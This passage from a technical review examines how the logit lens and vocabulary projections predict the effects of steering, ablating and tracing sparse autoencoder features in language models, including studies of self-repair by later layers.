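We can then add one more layer between the edit and the unembedding, with a single neuron that adds (0, 2) times the amount by which the first coordinate exceeds 3. In the unedited run, the first coordinate does not exceed 3, so the neuron adds nothing. After the edit, it exceeds 3 by 1, so the neuron adds (0, 2) and the final state is (4, 6).

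| Run | Final state | "cat" | "dog" | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (3, 4) | 0.849 | 1.131 | 0.283 |
| (1, 0) added, later layer frozen | (4, 4) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| (1, 0) added, later layer responds | (4, 6) | 0.784 | 1.177 | 0.392 |

Steering towards "cat" lowers its logit by 0.064 in total. The direct effect is +0.151, so the indirect effect is about −0.22. The probability of "cat" falls from 43% to 40%, whereas the direct effect alone would have raised it to 50%. Steering the other way, by subtracting (1, 0), leaves the neuron off and also lowers "cat", to a logit of 0.632.

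There is nothing exotic about this neuron. MLP layers consist of neurons that read some directions and write others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, writes the first-order effect of steering on the logits, in slightly different symbols, as

$$\Delta\pi \approx \delta\, J(h)\, d_i$$

where $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the state at the edited layer. At the last layer, $J(h)$ contains only the normalization and the unembedding. At an earlier layer it also contains every later attention and MLP layer's response, which varies with the context. The vocabulary projection replaces $J(h)$ with one fixed matrix.

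### Sorting features by their token lists

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, credit Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin with suggesting in 2024 that the logit lens could help interpret SAE features from their weights. Bloom and Lin worked with features from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and looked at the shape of the whole distribution of token scores as well as the top-scoring tokens.

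For most features, the scores form a rough bell curve, with a few related tokens scoring well above the rest. Bloom and Lin named some of the less common shapes. A "prediction feature" has a heavy right tail and promotes a recognisable set of tokens, such as present-tense verbs. A "suppression feature" has a heavy left tail and lowers the scores of such a set. A "partition feature" has two peaks because it raises about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest, typically according to whether a token starts with a space or a capital letter.

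Bloom and Lin also tested whether a set of tokens chosen in advance, such as verbs ending in "-ing" or common first names, clustered near the top of a feature's ranking. One feature's ten highest-scoring tokens suggested that it promoted pairs of capital letters, but the test suggested that it promoted all-capital tokens in general. This is a useful way to form hypotheses with little effort. But the categories describe direct effects, and they cautioned that these do not capture everything a feature does.

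### Why an incoherent list does not mean no effect

The top ten tokens are a tiny sample of the vocabulary, so a partition feature's top ten can look random even when the feature shifts the odds between tokens with and without a leading space.

A feature can also affect the output with almost no projection onto the vocabulary. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) used singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions of GPT-2's unembedding matrix by how strongly the matrix stretches them. The last dozen or so have almost no effect on the logits. Certain neurons write almost exclusively into those directions. They make the state longer without adding to any logit, so they directly change only $r$.

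The toy model can show this with a third coordinate that neither token's unembedding vector uses. The state (3, 4, 0) gives logits of 1.039 and 1.386. The vector (0, 0, 5) has a projection of zero for both tokens, but adding it to the state lowers the logits to 0.735 and 0.980. The tokens keep the same order, but the model is less confident.

Some SAE features lie in this near-null space too. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that three quarters of them are active on a large share of tokens, and that it is hard to tell what they do from the tokens they are active on. Some changed the entropy of the output, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, much more than a random baseline did, while others had a negligible effect on entropy when ablated. An unreadable projection is therefore poor evidence of whether changing a feature will affect the output.

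The remaining possibility is that later layers turn the feature into something readable. The Eiffel Tower feature that Louapre steered had "lump" and "stalk" among its top tokens, yet the steered model wrote about the tower. Liu and Deng identified one possible route, through the next attention layer. They projected decoder directions through that layer's query and key matrices, which determine which positions attend to which, and flagged features that, by this calculation, either concentrate their attention on a few other features or attract a lot of it.

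Ablating a feature flagged for its queries changed the attention pattern far more than ablating a control feature did, with median ratios of 43 to 2,161 across the sets of tests. For features flagged as keys, the median ratios were 9 to 37. In both Gemma models studied, features without a coherent token list tended to have stronger attention scores. These results establish that ablating the features affects attention, but not whether the change in attention alters the next token.

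### Input scores and output scores

Even a coherent list is ambiguous. If "primary" heads a feature's list, the feature may promote the word, or it may detect the word and have a direction that still resembles the word's embedding. Arad and colleagues separate these cases with two scores, both calculated from $L_i$, the 20 highest-scoring tokens in the feature's projection.

For the input score, they take up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and find the token in each where its activation peaks. With $A_i$ as the set of those tokens, the score is the fraction that also appear in the projection:

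$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in A_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|A_i|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the activation of the most active feature there. They then find the token in $L_i$ that the model ranks highest, with rank $k$ and probability $p$, and calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{k}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{edited}} - P_{\mathrm{unedited}}$$

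where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Gemma-2 has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is almost 1 for any token with a noticeable probability. On a neutral prompt the listed tokens start with almost no probability. In practice, then, the output score is close to the probability that the best-placed listed token reaches under strong steering.

Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random SAE features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both, and most had at least one score near zero.

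In one of their examples, a layer-8 feature has five variants of "primary" as its top tokens, an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no obvious effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers had apparently treated the change as input and predicted what comes after it, which is roughly what the extra neuron did in the cat and dog example. Another feature, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants as its top tokens, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

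The few features with high scores on both measures behaved less predictably than one might expect from those scores. One has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it repeatedly produced "lenses", which is further down the list. For features like this, the projection predicts the topic of the output but not the exact word.

### Selecting features by output score

To test whether the output score helps choose features for steering, Arad and colleagues generated 50 short continuations for each feature and counted the tokens from $L_i$ in each. Without selection, the average count was 0.5 to 0.6. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, it rose to 1.1 to 1.4. A threshold of just 0.01 discarded about 60% of the features and raised the average by around 0.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

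Some of this gain could come from choosing later layers, where output scores are higher. But the average still rose from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4 when the researchers started with only late-layer features.

The experiment is partly circular because the score used for selection and the measure of success are based on the same 20 tokens. It does show that the effect on one neutral prompt is a good guide to the effect across the 50 prompts used for the continuations, 49 of which were different. This is useful because the output score takes about six seconds per feature to compute on a single GPU.

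A less circular test used AxBench, which rates concept, instruction-following and fluency and combines the ratings into one score from 0 to 2, the same scale Louapre used. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average combined score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

Arad and colleagues' main claim is a two- to threefold improvement, measured against the lower SAE scores published in AxBench. Compared with their own unselected features, the gains are 86% and 21%. The layer-20 results also vary with the threshold, averaging 0.373 at 0.001 and 0.338 at the stricter 0.01.

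AxBench pairs each concept with a particular feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept from the average. The remaining concepts may simply be easier to steer. Even so, the selected features scored far below a plain prompt, for which AxBench reports a score of about 1.07.

### Picking features from the weights alone

The output score still needs a run of the model. Liu and Deng tried to identify features with predictable effects without one. They call a feature "semantic" if its projection meets three criteria:

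- its top ten tokens are spelled similarly
- the embeddings of those ten tokens point in similar directions
- its scores are concentrated on a few tokens, measured by a low entropy over the top 100.

Each cutoff was the median for a layer two thirds of the way through the model, and the same cutoffs applied to every layer. On average, about 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B. These shares depend heavily on the cutoffs. In Gemma-2-2B, raising the cutoffs from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the share from 50% to 10%. The pattern across layers changes much less with the cutoffs.

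That pattern differs between the models. In Gemma, the share is high in early layers, falls in the middle and rises again at the end. In Llama, it starts near zero and climbs to more than half at the last layer. Gemma uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an early feature can have a coherent list of output tokens simply because it recognises an input token. Llama has separate matrices, and its early features look coherent only when one projects their encoder columns onto the embedding matrix. This suggests that coherent lists in Gemma's early layers often describe what a feature detects, which is consistent with the high input scores Arad and colleagues found there.

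Liu and Deng then zero-ablated 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most, cut it off at the token where the activation peaks, and measured the change in the next-token logit of the feature's top projected token. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the ablation. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and is zero if the probabilities are identical.

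The control for each semantic feature was a feature from the same layer that failed all three criteria, was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of the same length to within 5%. The table gives medians, except in the last column, which gives the share of pairs in which the semantic feature changed the logit more than its control did.

| Model and layer | Logit change, semantic | Logit change, control | KL, semantic | KL, control | Semantic larger |
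|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 5 | 1.36 | 0.039 | 0.036 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 10 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 15 | 1.19 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.0001 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 0.82 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.0002 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 25 | 1.23 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.0003 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 30 | 2.13 | 0.047 | 0.101 | 0.0003 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 35 | 3.46 | 0.047 | 0.231 | 0.0003 | 100% |
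| Gemma-2-9B, 40 | 7.13 | 0.031 | 0.378 | 0.0005 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | 1.21 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.0035 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 1.88 | 0.106 | 0.130 | 0.0023 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 20 | 2.25 | 0.078 | 0.183 | 0.0034 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 2.93 | 0.094 | 0.307 | 0.0032 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 24 | 3.74 | 0.104 | 0.192 | 0.0048 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 26 | 3.60 | 0.125 | 0.257 | 0.0023 | 96% |
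| Llama-3.1-8B, 28 | 4.02 | 0.104 | 0.221 | 0.0019 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 30 | 4.64 | 0.094 | 0.123 | 0.0017 | 88% |

The logit changes are large and mostly grow towards the end of the network, as expected if the direct effect matters more when fewer layers remain to respond to the change. But the gap between the semantic features and the controls is probably inflated, because Liu and Deng matched only the length of the decoder direction, not the activation that multiplies it. They tested each semantic feature where its activation was strongest, while its control only had to be active there, so many of the semantic deletions were probably much larger. This could also help explain why their KL divergence is about twenty to several hundred times that of the controls, since KL divergence measures changes across all tokens, not just the one the semantic feature promotes.

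The table also reports absolute changes, so an increase in a token's logit would count as an effect, even though removing a feature that promotes the token should lower it. Cho and colleagues checked the direction for single-token features and found that deleting one lowered its token's logit in 178 of 208 layer conditions.

Liu and Deng found a median logit change of 1.36 at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B, while Arad and colleagues found near-zero output scores in early layers. These results seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different things. If the other logits stay the same, a change of 1.36 multiplies a token's odds by about four, which raises a one-in-a-million token to about four in a million. This is a clear effect on the logit, but it barely changes the output score. Liu and Deng also used each feature's most favourable text, whereas Arad and colleagues used a prompt unrelated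 to the feature.

To test what the projection can predict about side effects, Duan steered 300 SAE features in each of four models. He tried to forecast, from statistics collected beforehand, whether the logits would change in the same direction across contexts and how many later features would change. The best predictor of disturbance to other features was the projection's statistics in Pythia-70M, how crowded the feature's decoder direction was by others in GPT-2 Small, and the encoder's geometry in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B, both geometry and the projection were strong predictors. The projection is therefore somewhat useful for screening features, but researchers have to determine which statistic to trust for each model and SAE.

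### Predicting success for other steering vectors

The logit lens has also predicted the effects of steering vectors that don't come from an SAE well. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied difference-of-means vectors. To steer towards "Europe", for example, one averages the states for prompts whose answer is "Europe", subtracts the average for prompts whose answer is "Asia", and adds the difference to the states for the "Asia" prompts. Billa measured success by the rise in the probability of the target token.

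Billa's predictor, $A_{\mathrm{lin}}(\ell)$, applies the lens to whole states rather than to the steering direction. It is the fraction of prompts for which the top token in the readout at layer $\ell$ is the correct answer. Billa tested five models on 24 pairs of concepts, such as metal and wood or solid and liquid. Across the pairs, the highest $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model.

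Concepts that the lens never detects also never steer the model, which accounts for some of that correlation. Among concepts with a peak $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. It also depended on using concept pairs with closely matched formats. With more varied tasks, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

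The predictor also helped to choose layers. In Gemma-2-2B, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris, France". The same method changed nothing at layer 13, the middle of the network, where the readout was never correct. A trained linear classifier, by contrast, could separate the answers with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect, so being able to read a concept from a state is evidently not enough to steer with it.

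Billa explains the result through the direct effect. If $C$ stands for normalization followed by unembedding, then $C(h+d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$, and steering works if $C(d)$ gives the target token a high score. This ignores later layers and the rescaling by $r$, although few layers remain after the point where steering worked best in Gemma. The target's score in $C(d)$, the counterpart of an SAE feature's vocabulary projection, correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84. It also accounts for one of the failures, on even and odd numbers, where steering hardly worked despite a moderate $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ of 0.27. Thousands of other tokens outranked the target in $C(d)$.

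Gender is Billa's other example of a failure, which supposedly happened because "she" was already likely before steering. The evidence is shaky because the discussion gives an effect of 0.012 but the appendix lists 0.151, which would make gender one of the more steerable concepts.

To classify cases, Billa adds $A_{\mathrm{mlp}}$, the accuracy of the readout after a small trained network has adjusted the state. This gives three regimes:

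| Regime | $A_{\mathrm{mlp}}$ | $A_{\mathrm{lin}}$ | Billa's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept absent | low | low | no steering method works |
| Present but not aligned with the output | high | low | difference-of-means fails, other methods may work |
| Aligned with the output | high | high | difference-of-means works |

The prediction for absent concepts seems too strong. Steering can add information that a state didn't contain, so failing to read a concept from a state doesn't show that steering couldn't add it.

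Billa expects SAE features to be most useful in the middle regime, and he describes amplifying them as a nonlinear method. The encoder is nonlinear, but steering with a feature adds a fixed direction, as difference-of-means does. If an SAE feature succeeds in this regime, it must be because later layers respond better to its direction or strength. Billa tested no SAE features and leaves the comparison to future work.

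## How does removing a feature change the logit lens at later layers?

Suppose an experimenter removes the refrigeration feature at layer 10, and the logit lens at that layer then scores "freezer" 2 logits lower. If no later layer reacts, the residual stream carries the loss upwards, and the change in the readout at a later layer $k$ is roughly

$$\Delta R^{k}_v \approx -\frac{z_i\, d_i G w_v}{\sigma(h^{k})}$$

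The numerator is the same at every layer, but the denominator usually grows because each layer adds to the stream. If the state is twice as large at layer 20 as at layer 10, the loss shrinks from 2 logits to 1 even if no layer compensates for the removal. A measured loss of 0.4 at layer 20 would mean that the layers in between restored 0.6, and a loss of 1.8 would mean that they added 0.8 to the loss. A shrinking loss is therefore evidence of compensation only if it shrinks faster than it does with the later layers frozen.

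### Removing features tied to one word

Cho and colleagues removed SAE features that respond to a single word, then read the logit lens at later layers. They surveyed 3.9 million features from six models on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAEs. They grouped the SAEs into three families by how their developers trained them: GemmaScope (together with a similar set for GPT-2), LlamaScope, and BatchTopK SAEs from the research community.

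The ablations covered far fewer features. To qualify, a feature's decoder direction needed a cosine similarity above 0.2 with some token's embedding, and its lead over the next-closest token had to be larger than for 99% of the features in its layer. Between 1 and 328 features per layer qualified. Cho and colleagues zero-ablated each one wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, and reported three measures:

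- **Necessity** is the change in the token's final logit, averaged over the positions where the feature is active. A layer passes if removing its features lowers their tokens' logits significantly more than removing controls of similar activation does, after correction across 208 layer tests.
- **Anchoring** is a significant change in the token's logit-lens readout at a later layer, again compared with controls. A source layer counts as anchoring if at least one later layer shows such a change.
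- **Recovery** is the share of features whose token stays within twice its earlier average rank in the readout at the layer of the ablation. A floor of 5 prevents a top-ranked token from failing because it slipped a place or two.

| Model and SAEs | Layers passing necessity | Layers that anchor | Recovery | Median logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% | −0.0024 |
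| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% | −0.0050 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% | −0.0055 |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% | −0.0030 |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% | −0.0270 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% | −0.3744 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% | −0.0031 |

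In total, 178 of the 208 layers passed the necessity test. GemmaScope and BatchTopK features were anchored at 92 to 100% of source layers, and LlamaScope features at 31 to 34%. Cho and colleagues conclude that GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are "causally anchored" but LlamaScope features are "locally redundant", meaning that other features can stand in for them.

The necessity result well supports the direction of the effect, but most of the effects are tiny. The median logit change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by about a quarter of a percent. Removing a feature changed the logit by more than 0.1 for only 13% of content-noun features, the largest category, compared with 58% of number features.

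The measured logit is also less relevant for early features. An early single-word feature is typically active on the word itself, where the model is predicting the next word. Necessity then measures how much less likely the model is to repeat the word when the feature is removed, but text seldom repeats a word immediately. A late feature may instead be active just before its word, where the same measure is much more relevant.

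The control features may be too weak a comparison. Cho and colleagues matched them to the word features on average activation when active, but describe measuring them at the same positions as the word features. A randomly drawn SAE feature is inactive at most positions, so some of the control ablations may have removed nothing. That would fit the controls' median logit change, which was close to zero in every configuration.

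### What recovery measures

Recovery compares two readouts from the same layer, before any later layer has run. It therefore doesn't measure a fall and later return in the token's rank, even though the paper's abstract says that the token "returns". High recovery shows that the token still ranks about as highly when the logit lens is applied to the rest of the state. It doesn't show whether later layers compensate for the removed feature. It isn't even good evidence that other features keep the token's rank high, because the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ could be doing so instead.

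At least 99.96% of the controls "recovered", since removing an unrelated feature hardly changes the token's rank. A score of 98% could therefore mean that the state holds spare copies of the token, or that the removed feature contributed little to the token's readout.

Recovery can be high even when necessity is significant. If "freezer" scores 20 in the same-layer readout and the second-ranked token scores 14, removing a feature that supplies 3 of those 20 leaves "freezer" in first place. The feature then counts as recovered, but it also counts as necessary if the loss persists to the output. The recovery threshold is also lenient for low-ranked tokens, since a token that falls from rank 10,000 to 19,000 still passes.

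Llama-3.1-8B's features had nearly the highest possible recovery but also by far the largest median effect on the output, a drop of 0.37 logits, which cuts a token's odds by about 31%. Calling these features redundant would be misleading if it implied that they could be removed without consequence.

The selected features point towards a token's input embedding, which could explain this combination. In Llama, unlike in Gemma, that direction may barely overlap with the unembedding direction that the lens uses. Recovery would then be high whether or not the state held a spare copy. Removing the feature could still lower the final logit by affecting later layers that use the token's identity. Selecting Llama features by their alignment with the unembedding matrix would test this explanation.

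Some evidence suggests that several features contribute to the same token's logit. In one test at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the single-word features lowered their tokens' logits by 1.91 on average, and removing the most closely aligned other features lowered them by 1.32. But an experimenter would have to remove features together to show that they are redundant. If either of two features can keep the logit high alone, removing both should lower it by much more than the sum of the two separate reductions.

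### Why early and late removals differ

In Gemma-2-2B, removing a feature from the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.262 with GemmaScope and 0.182 with BatchTopK. Removing one from the first quarter lowered it by an average of 0.020 and 0.006, respectively. However, across the two smaller Gemma models, removing early features disturbed later readouts 4 to 16 times as much as removing late ones. Cho and colleagues infer that early features affect what later layers compute, while late features affect the output directly.

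The disturbance score is a total over all later layers, however, and more layers come after an early layer than a late one. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it and one in the last quarter has about 3, a ratio of roughly seven. The totals for GemmaScope on Gemma-2-2B, 29,000 and 4,000, have about the same ratio, so early and late removals caused similar disturbance per later layer. Of the four comparisons, only BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, at 64,000 against 4,000, shows a clearly larger difference than the number of layers would produce.

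These scores are probably changes in rank, since logits don't reach tens of thousands. A small change in a token's logit can change its rank a lot in the middle of the ranking, where thousands of tokens have nearly equal logits. The lens is also less reliable at early layers, so an early readout can change a lot with little effect on the model's prediction.

The use of ranks might also explain an inconsistency in the Llama results, where 31 source layers passed the necessity test but only 10 anchored anything. The last layer's readout is the model's own output, so a removal that significantly lowers the final logit should also count as anchoring there. Presumably the two tests measure different quantities, or the anchoring test leaves out the last layer.

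The output effect grows with depth in Gemma but not in Llama. Llama's largest average drop was 1.83 logits, at layer 1, and its average drops over the last six layers with more than one feature were between 0.1 and 0.6. The simplest explanation for the growth in Gemma is the direct effect. The final normalization divides every contribution by the size of the final state, so a feature from an early layer, where the residual stream has a smaller norm, tends to affect the output less.

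### Are the differences due to the SAEs?

Cho and colleagues write in their abstract that GemmaScope and BatchTopK features are anchored and LlamaScope features redundant "on the same base model", but their experiments never compare LlamaScope with the other families on the same model. They used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and on DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama, and the other families only on Gemma and GPT-2. The family therefore changes together with the model, its tokenizer, its training data and whether it has a separate unembedding matrix, and any of these could produce the difference.

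Sample size may contribute. Most Llama layers after the ninth had fewer than 60 qualifying features, and the anchoring that did occur was concentrated in the first ten layers, which usually had more. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, because BatchTopK on Gemma-3-1B anchored at 24 of 25 layers, some with as few as 25 features.

Two comparisons of features within the same model seem to give conflicting results. The larger one used 627 pairs of features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, with each pair matched by model, token and layer. Removing the BatchTopK feature changed the token's final rank by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for the GemmaScope feature, and disturbed later readouts almost twice as much. Recovery was nearly the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

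The other comparison varied the activation function between SAEs with the same dictionary size at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. JumpReLU features did more damage than TopK features, with average rank changes of 311 and 200 respectively ($p = 0.036$, $N = 142$). GemmaScope also uses JumpReLU, so if the activation function explained the first result, JumpReLU should have done less damage. Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function can't be the main cause and that the training recipe is the remaining candidate.

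The two comparisons differ too much to support this conclusion. BatchTopK differs from TopK, the BatchTopK dictionaries were twice as wide as the GemmaScope ones, and the controlled test covered only one early layer. The direction also depends on the measure. Measured by logits, the sparsest TopK SAE, with 25 active features per position, showed the largest drop (−0.152), while the three JumpReLU SAEs were all near −0.04. With 100 active features, the TopK drop was only −0.036. A plausible reason is that each feature represents more of the state when fewer are active.

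Better evidence for the recipe comes from comparing two JumpReLU SAEs at the same layer of the same model. Removing GemmaScope features did much less damage than removing features of a community SAE of similar width. Cho and colleagues suggest that GemmaScope's unit-length decoder directions reduce the size of each removal. Unit length alone can't explain the difference, because a longer direction with a proportionally smaller activation removes the same vector.

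Even with the model and layer fixed, the effect of removing a feature can depend heavily on the choice of SAE. For the token "al" at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, removing the GemmaScope feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing the BatchTopK feature lowered it by 2.72. Results were more similar across SAEs for tokens from code and mathematics. For 93% of those pairs, the number of later layers the feature anchored differed by at most two between the two SAEs, compared with 29% for function words. An ablation measures the effect of removing the particular vector an SAE assigns to a feature, so its result can't be treated as a fact about how the model represents the word.

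### Compensation by later layers

Later layers compensate for some removals, which researchers call self-repair. The early evidence comes from ablating parts of the model, not SAE features. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt, then applied the unembedding to the output of every later layer. In their examples, a later attention layer raised the logit of the model's top token more than it normally did. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered that logit, lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers.

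In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while running models on ordinary training text, and measured self-repair as the indirect effect on the correct token's logit. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

One repair mechanism needs no response from any attention or MLP layer. Removing a vector usually shortens the final state, which raises the normalization's scaling factor $r$ above 1 and amplifies what remains. Take a token with a logit of 15, a direct effect of −0.5 and $r = 1.02$. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the direct effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. But the rescaling affects every token, as it did in the cat and dog example. If a rival token has a logit of 14, the first token's lead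 falls from 1 to 0.51, close to the 0.50 it would be without rescaling. A good part of this "repair" therefore comes from measuring one logit instead of the difference between two.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, but warn that this figure is rough. Zero-ablation makes the problem worse. Zero-ablating one head in Pythia-160M shortened the final state on every token they examined, while replacing the head's output with its output from another text did so on 91% of tokens. They suggest either freezing the normalization or avoiding zero-ablation.

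Rushing and Nanda's other mechanism is "anti-erasure". Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found that a small number of neurons often caused much of this effect, though the neurons involved varied between prompts.

A more speculative idea is that later layers detect whether a task still needs doing. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that copy the right name into a sentence, and backup heads that take over when those heads are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether normalization causes this backup behaviour. Its method separates known backup heads from others with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.983 when the normalization scale was frozen, so rescaling doesn't explain the backup behaviour there.

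A more recent proposal is that most of the apparent backups were never waiting to be switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, they varied its strength, $\lambda$, from 1 (unedited) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the value for the opposite verdict). The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

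$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope when their contribution was plotted against the strength of the signal. In 52 of these the slope was negative, so the component already opposed the signal in the unedited model and opposed it less as the signal weakened. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would instead give a flat line with a bend. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well.

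Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization. They measured the logit gap between "true" and "false" tokens, which rescaling affects less than a single logit, so this result needn't contradict the 30% figure. Their evidence comes from a narrow task and from components selected because they write truth-related words, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not be typical.

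This kind of opposition is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they doubled the earlier layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed that output, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the removed output instead, most strongly in early layers. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, which has well-documented backup heads, so it can't account for all self-repair.

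If one layer writes a feature and the next layer mostly cancels it, removing the feature will cause a large loss in the logit lens at the layer that wrote it, but may cause very little two layers later. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this cancellation could also explain why steering needs such large coefficients, although they did not test this.

### How compensation biases ablation estimates

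If later layers restored 70% of what an ablation removed, as they did for whole attention layers, the measured effect would be only 30% of the feature's direct contribution. Matched controls don't correct for this, because removing a control that contributes nothing to the token's logit leaves later layers nothing to restore, so only the feature's estimate shrinks.

The bias also varies with the feature's layer, because more later layers could compensate for the removal of an early feature than a late one. This could account for some of the growth in output effects that Cho and colleagues saw across Gemma's layers. Self-repair also varies so much between tokens that an average effect near zero can hide cases where the feature mattered a great deal. The error can also go the other way, when later layers malfunction without their usual input and the total effect exceeds the direct one.

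It is unclear how much of this applies to SAE features. McGrath and colleagues listed a Hydra effect for features as an open question in 2023, and the results of Cho and colleagues don't settle it, because a total over later layers doesn't show whether the loss shrinks from one layer to the next. Settling it would require measuring the loss at each later layer, with and without those layers frozen, at several strengths of suppression. A loss that shrinks only in the unfrozen run would show compensation. How that compensation grows with the strength of suppression would help distinguish a backup that switches on in response from an opposing effect that was already present.

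The total effect of ablating a feature, including any compensation, is the right measure for someone who plans to delete that feature from a working model. It shouldn't be used to rank features by how much they contribute in the unmodified model, and a small effect alone doesn't justify leaving a feature out of an explanation of the model's behaviour.

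## How does changing a feature affect features at later layers?

Researchers can follow an edit through the network with an SAE at a later layer as well as with token scores. For example, the SAE can show whether removing the refrigeration feature also switches off a feature for food storage, even if neither feature has much effect on the next token.

Each later feature reads the edited stream through its own encoder column. Let $e_j$ be that column for feature $j$ at layer $k$, so the feature's score is $s_j = h^k e_j + b_j$. Adding $\delta d_i$ at an earlier layer $\ell$ changes the score by

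$$\Delta s_j = \delta\, d_i e_j + \sum_{n=\ell+1}^{k} \big(\Delta a^{n} + \Delta m^{n}\big)\, e_j$$

The direct term, $\delta\, d_i e_j$, multiplies the earlier feature's decoder direction by the later feature's encoder direction. Apart from $\delta$, it depends only on the weights of the two SAEs. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) puts these products for all pairs of features into one matrix, which can be used to look up a feature's ancestors at an earlier layer. The direct term omits the responses of the attention and MLP layers in between. It is also zero at later token positions, because an edit can reach them only through attention.

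Two features can have a large product without ever interacting. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) calculated similar products for transcoders, a relative of SAEs. Even among the very largest positive products, a significant proportion were between features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. These products are probably accidental, a result of packing many directions into one space. A large negative product is harder to dismiss, because it may be why the two features are never active together.

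### Thresholds

A small change in a feature's score can have a large effect on its activation, or none. Suppose a JumpReLU feature at layer 20 has a threshold of 2, and removing the refrigeration feature at layer 10 lowers its score by 0.3. If the score was 6, the activation falls to 5.7. If the score was 1.5, the feature was already inactive and stays inactive. If the score was 2.1, it falls to 1.8 and the activation drops from 2.1 to zero, seven times the change predicted from the gradient.

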